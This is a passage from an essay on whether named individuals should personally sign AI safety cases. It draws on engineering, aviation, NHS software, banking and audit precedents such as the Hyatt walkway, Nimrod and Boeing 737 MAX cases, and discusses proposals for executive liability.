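*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1988) explains what went wrong. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same steel rods, which ran down from the roof. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints. When a technician asked about the change, Duncan said it was "basically the same". He also assured an architect that it was sound, without having done the calculations. Even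 the original joints did not meet the city's building code.

The engineers then missed a second chance. The atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the firm agreed to check the design of the whole atrium for an extra fee. Gillum promised to personally look at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

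Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate for gross negligence and misconduct, and the court upheld the decision. Gillum also gave up his registration in Wisconsin, where the examining board accepted the surrender on condition that he not reapply without its approval (Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors, 1988).

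The court defined gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which is closer to recklessness than California's definition. In other ways Missouri's law was much harder on the signer than an ordinary negligence claim. The engineers argued that firms like theirs customarily left such joints to the fabricator. The court called custom irrelevant, because a Missouri statute made an engineer who sealed any drawing responsible for the whole engineering project unless he disclaimed the other parts in writing. Gillum was therefore responsible for Duncan's mistakes as well as his own. The board also didn't need to prove that each mistake had helped cause the collapse, and could have disciplined both men even if the walkways had never fallen. A board with the same powers could discipline the signer in the invented example for never asking about the contractors' filters, even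 if no contractor had misused the model.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel escaped onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

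Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire risk was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately kept from its customer how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team also signed it off, and later classified the fire risk as "Tolerable".

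Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The extra signatures may have made matters worse, because each organisation could believe that another had read the safety case.

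The review criticised ten people by name. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* lists them, including George Baber, the officer who led the ministry's team. Haddon-Cave found that Baber had not taken reasonable care in signing off the project. One of Baber's subordinates had handed the work to Frank Walsh, a civilian safety manager who should never have been given it, because he had too little experience and almost no supervision. Haddon-Cave thought Walsh's worst failing was covering over his mistakes when he realised he had overlooked hazards. Walsh had faced the choice discussed in the previous section, whether to report his own error.

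The personal consequences were slight. The RAF had promoted Baber by the time the review appeared. Its police began investigating him and another officer in December 2009, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011), but the court martial never happened. Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* reports that Baber answered "no comment" to every question and never faced disciplinary action. He retired and took an executive job with a supplier to the ministry. One victim's mother said investigators had told her that nearly everyone they approached refused to give a statement, and that BAE's staff had sent identical letters declining to help.

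Haddon-Cave's inquiry established who had approved what and led to an independent regulator for military aviation. The police who investigated later learned little from the people he had named. An AI developer that wants a full account of a failure should therefore think about how to get it before anyone starts preparing a prosecution.

### The Algo Centre mall

On 23 June 2012, part of the rooftop car park at the Algo Centre mall in Elliot Lake, Ontario, fell into the building and killed two women. Water and salt had leaked through the roof for more than thirty years and rusted a steel connection. Seven weeks before the collapse, Robert Wood and Gregory Saunders had signed an inspection report that called the beams "structurally sound". Saunders was the only licensed engineer to sign, because Ontario's engineering regulator had suspended Wood's licence for not taking the exams it ordered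 after an earlier case.

Saunders had never visited the mall. According to Engineering Dimensions' *Decision and Reasons* (2016), he met Wood at the office, looked through Wood's photographs and accepted what Wood told him. He did not ask for field notes or check the firm's files for earlier reports on the mall. Wood had not measured the beams, and Saunders did not ask whether he had. Saunders had reason to be careful, because the regulator had already disciplined both men over a bridge. In that case, too, he had relied on Wood and sealed drawings without visiting the site.

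Wood also admitted altering the report after his partner, Saunders, had signed it, according to Newstalk 1010's *Former engineer found not guilty in Elliot Lake mall collapse*. Global News' *Inquiry report into deadly Elliot Lake mall collapse due this morning* adds that he did so to appease the mall's owner.

Saunders admitted professional misconduct and agreed to a suspension, a fine and a reprimand. British Columbia's engineering association also suspended him for seven months (APEGBC, *Reasons and Decision and Order*, 2016). In 2017 a judge acquitted Wood of criminal negligence. According to SooToday's *'Plenty of blame to go around,' in Elliot Lake mall collapse*, the judge found that Wood's work was "shoddy, sloppy and even inadequate" and might amount to negligence in a civil claim. The judge acquitted him because other engineers and architects had inspected the mall over the years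 and also found it sound, and because no expert had testified that failing to inspect the beam that gave way was a marked and substantial departure from reasonable practice. The Crown did not appeal, and Wood was the only person it charged (CTV News, *Crown won't appeal verdict in case of lone person facing charges*).

The public inquiry spread the blame more widely, to owners who hid the leaks, officials who ignored complaints and engineers who wrote reports to please their clients, according to extracts in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *The Elliot Lake Report* (2014). It recommended that engineers should not alter a report simply because a client asks. People who sign AI safety cases face stronger pressure to please the client, because their only client is usually their employer.

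### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Part of Mark Forkner's job as Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX was to tell the FAA what airline pilots would need to learn about the aircraft. He had not certified that its flight-control program, MCAS, was safe. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report because it understood that the program would activate only in rare high-speed conditions. In November 2016, Forkner saw it activate at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he then hid the discovery because a simulator training requirement would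 have cost Boeing money.

Prosecutors argued that an honest error became fraud on the day Forkner discovered it and kept quiet. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him how they had changed MCAS, and that the government was making him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. In January 2021, Boeing had settled a criminal charge over the same events for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In that settlement, Boeing admitted that two technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and the Justice Department accepted that senior management had not facilitated the deception.

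Other Boeing employees have a job much closer to an AI signer's. The FAA lets manufacturers choose staff to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, so these certifiers judge their own employer's product. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the certifiers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

In December 2020, Congress made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a certifier's work. A supervisor who does so can face a civil penalty. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving the certifier other duties that conflict with the approval. The manufacturer also may not stop certifiers from talking to the FAA. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reorganised the certifiers' management to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

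A similar rule for outside evaluators would have told OpenAI's safety staff, including Korbak, what they were free to say to METR.

### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) requires something very like an AI safety case for health software. Standard DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or clinic that uses it. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. The officer approves a safety case report based on a log of the ways the software could harm patients.

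Suppose a prescribing program warns doctors about allergies. The maker's officer can check that the program displays each warning correctly, but only the hospital's officer can check that the hospital has connected it to the right patient records. The two sign-offs cover different evidence, whereas in the Nimrod case QinetiQ and the ministry approved the same reports without reading them.

Officers also risk more than their jobs. A doctor who approved a safety case without reading it might have to answer to the General Medical Council, which can end a medical career. That gives the officer a good reason to refuse, and one that an employer will understand. But senior management, not the officer, makes the final decision on whether to deploy the software. There is also little published evidence on whether the officers have made software safer.

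The scheme already covers some AI. NHS England's 2025 guidance applies both standards to tools that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. The officers approve the finished tool for use with patients, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside it can release that model without a clinical safety officer.

### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that Britain's top bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, whose responsibilities are set out in a written statement.

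If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament first passed a version that required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped it before it took effect.

One banking case resembles careless sign-off of an AI safety case. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not get at their money. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had accepted the supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier properly,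 which included getting enough evidence that the supplier was ready. It did not accuse him of dishonesty. TSB paid fines of £48.65 million.

Abarca's conduct was negligence, and the regulator fined him for it without any customer having to show that he owed them a duty of care. He also could not count on the kind of reimbursement that section 2802 gives signers in California, because the Financial Conduct Authority's rules forbid firms to pay their staff's regulatory fines or insure against them. The fine was small enough for a well-paid executive to bear, so the regulator could punish carelessness without ruining him.

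In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms may hesitate to tell their regulator that its rules don't work. Regulators have fined very few people for failing to take reasonable steps, so if the regime has changed behaviour, the written statements and the threat of a fine have probably influenced it more than actual fines.

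### Audit partners who sign by name

The best evidence on whether a personal signature improves work comes from accounting. British audit reports used to carry only the audit firm's name, but the Companies Act 2006 requires the partner in charge to sign in their own name as well. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li studied the change in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013).

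The study compared British companies' accounts from before and after the rule. It also used companies in countries whose rules had not changed, to allow for events that affected everyone. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the study used several indirect signs. One was abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that neither its cash flow nor its normal business explains. A large figure may mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them.

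After the rule took effect, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies only just met an earnings target. Auditors qualified their reports more often, recording a reservation about the accounts. Investors seemed to find reported profits more informative. Audit fees rose, which suggests that partners did more work or charged for the extra risk they felt.

The financial crisis overlapped with the British change, and a comparison with other countries cannot fully remove its effects. In later research, Allen Blay and colleagues found no clear improvement when the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little effect in the United States, where since 2017 firms have had to name the partner in a separate public form, but the partner does not personally sign the report. British partners put their names to the judgement itself, which may matter, but the British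 result may also have been partly a coincidence.

The British law expressly provides that signing does not add to the partner's civil liability. So if the signature did improve audits, the threat of being sued was probably not the reason. Partners may have taken more care because colleagues, clients and regulators could see whose work it was. AI developers could easily test this by publishing the names of the people who approve each safety case. The effect would probably be smaller than in auditing, because audit partners sign under detailed auditing standards and an inspector may later review their files.

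### Proposals to make AI executives answer personally

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), Giorgos Tsetis argues that the law should hold the people who run AI companies personally accountable. Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. He writes that personal responsibility for Nutrafol's products kept him awake at night and made him a better manager. He argues that personal accountability makes executives worry about problems that a checklist of required tests leaves out.

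He would hold executives liable only for certain failures: releasing a system they knew posed serious risks, ignoring or underfunding their safety teams, or hiding problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Most of these failures involve knowledge or concealment, so an honest signer would usually be safe. Underfunding is the exception, because an executive can honestly misjudge how much money a safety team needs.

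Tsetis's article is one investor's opinion, based mainly on his own experience. He overstates the gap in the law when he writes that nothing yet holds people at the top personally accountable, because *Frances T.* and *Toomey* already let Californian courts hold individual decision-makers liable. He is right that courts have not yet applied those rulings to an AI release.

The law in his former industry is much tougher than his proposal. Under American food law, which also covers supplements, executives can be convicted of a crime even if they didn't know of any wrongdoing. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, learned from the FDA that rats had infested a warehouse, and his staff told him they were dealing with it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. Park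 was fined only $250. But in 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

If that rule applied to AI, a chief executive could be convicted even if staff had sincerely assured them that the filters worked. Executives can avoid liability by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation, so the rule applies to people with real control and mostly not to advisers. The rule also depends on a clear offence. Selling food from a rat-infested warehouse is illegal whether or not anyone falls ill, but there is no equivalent legal definition of an unsafe AI model.

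In 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed something similar for large companies in general. Her Corporate Executive Accountability Act would have made it a crime for an executive to negligently allow certain violations at a company with more than $1 billion in revenue. Congress did not pass it.

California came closer to requiring a named signature for AI. Early drafts of SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, would have made a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, certify every year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. Perjury requires a statement the signer knows to be false, so this penalty too would not have applied to honest mistakes. Legislators later removed the perjury penalty but kept the signature, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 does not require any individual to sign.

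Academic work on AI liability has concentrated on companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue for much fuller records of how developers manage risk. Although the paper does not propose personal liability, a regime that held individuals responsible would need the same records. Without them, a regulator could not tell whether a signer had weighed and accepted a risk or never noticed it.

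### Who benefits and who gets blamed

The strongest reason to name a signer is that otherwise everyone can assume somebody else has checked. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) described a ministry with so many safety committees that it was hard to work out who was responsible for anything. But the Hyatt and Algo Centre cases show that naming a signer is not enough. Gillum and Saunders knew their signatures carried legal responsibility but still approved work they had not checked.

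Sharma argues that a signature can also give the signer the power to refuse, especially when their licence is at stake. They have that power only if the project cannot go ahead without their signature. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so naming its chair as the signer would increase the chair's exposure without giving them more control. The chief executive could still overrule the chair and could also blame them.

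Forkner was the only person to stand trial over the 737 MAX, and Wood was the only person the Crown charged over the mall, though many others had contributed in both cases. Prosecutors need evidence against an individual, and a signature or a careless message supplies it. Haddon-Cave warned that it is easy to blame the person holding the screwdriver or the clipboard and miss what the organisation did wrong. He recommended a "just culture" that holds people properly accountable without letting the search for blame get in the way of learning.

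Personal liability can also make signers refuse too often. Suppose giving approval exposes a safety reviewer to a 1% chance of losing $500,000 that nobody will reimburse, an expected cost of $5,000. If a month's delay costs the company $20 million and the reviewer nothing, a selfish reviewer will ask for another month of tests even when the tests are nearly useless. A chief executive with a large shareholding has the opposite bias, so a liability rule that makes the reviewer too cautious could still leave the chief executive too bold.

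In a survey published in 2005 by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering tests mainly to protect themselves. 42% said they had cut back their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures. The doctors faced steep insurance premiums and had an interest in overstating the harm, so the true figures may be lower. But AI developers have far fewer qualified reviewers than Pennsylvania has surgeons, and losing even a handful could leave safety cases to people who understand them less well.

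Unnecessary caution does less harm when it only delays a new model. If a safety case concerns mass deaths, a month of unnecessary testing may be acceptable, and a regulator could reasonably accept more defensive refusals to sign than it would for a model whose only risk is bad cooking advice.

### What AI developers could copy

Some features of these schemes need nothing but a decision by the developer. Others depend on institutions that AI does not yet have.

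| Feature | Where it exists | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Written record of who is responsible for what | Senior managers regime | Nothing new |
| Published signature on the approved document | British audits | Nothing new, though inspections would probably strengthen the effect |
| Separate sign-off by maker and user | NHS software | Business customers with enough expertise to check their own use |
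| Freedom from interference by managers | Aircraft certifiers | A company rule at first, and a statute to make it enforceable |
| Fines for failing to take reasonable steps | Senior managers regime | A regulator with technical staff and published expectations |
| Responsibility whatever the industry's custom | Missouri engineers | Technical standards as definite as a building code |
| Loss of the right to practise | Engineers and clinicians | A licensing body |

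Settled standards make the biggest difference. Missouri's board could compare the Hyatt's joints with the Kansas City building code, and the judge acquitted Wood partly because other professionals had reached the same conclusion from similar evidence. A regulator that applied a "reasonable steps" test to AI today would often have to decide for itself what counts as competent testing. It could still deal with failures that take no technical judgement to recognise, such as approving a report unread or ignoring a warning, and the worst failures in the Nimrod case were of this kind.

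Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards can fill part of the gap, because American courts can consider documents such as the government's AI Risk Management Framework when deciding what care was reasonable. But they warn against treating compliance as a formality. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear governance system encouraged what one study they cite calls the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, while formal procedures continued.

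Several of the safeguards missing in these accidents would be easy to adopt. A developer could lock the approved version of a safety case so that nobody can change it afterwards, as Wood did with his report. It could put the number of unresolved hazards on the first page, which would have made BAE's omissions much harder to hide. Each signer could state which evidence they examined themselves and which they took on trust. Missouri's engineers could limit their responsibility by disclaiming parts of a project in writing, and a signer at an AI developer could do the same for tests outside their expertise, as long as someone else signs for those tests.

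The statement would have to be specific to be useful. Saunders went through the mall report with Wood before signing it, so he could have truthfully written "I have reviewed the safety case" without having seen the beams or checked whether anyone had measured them.
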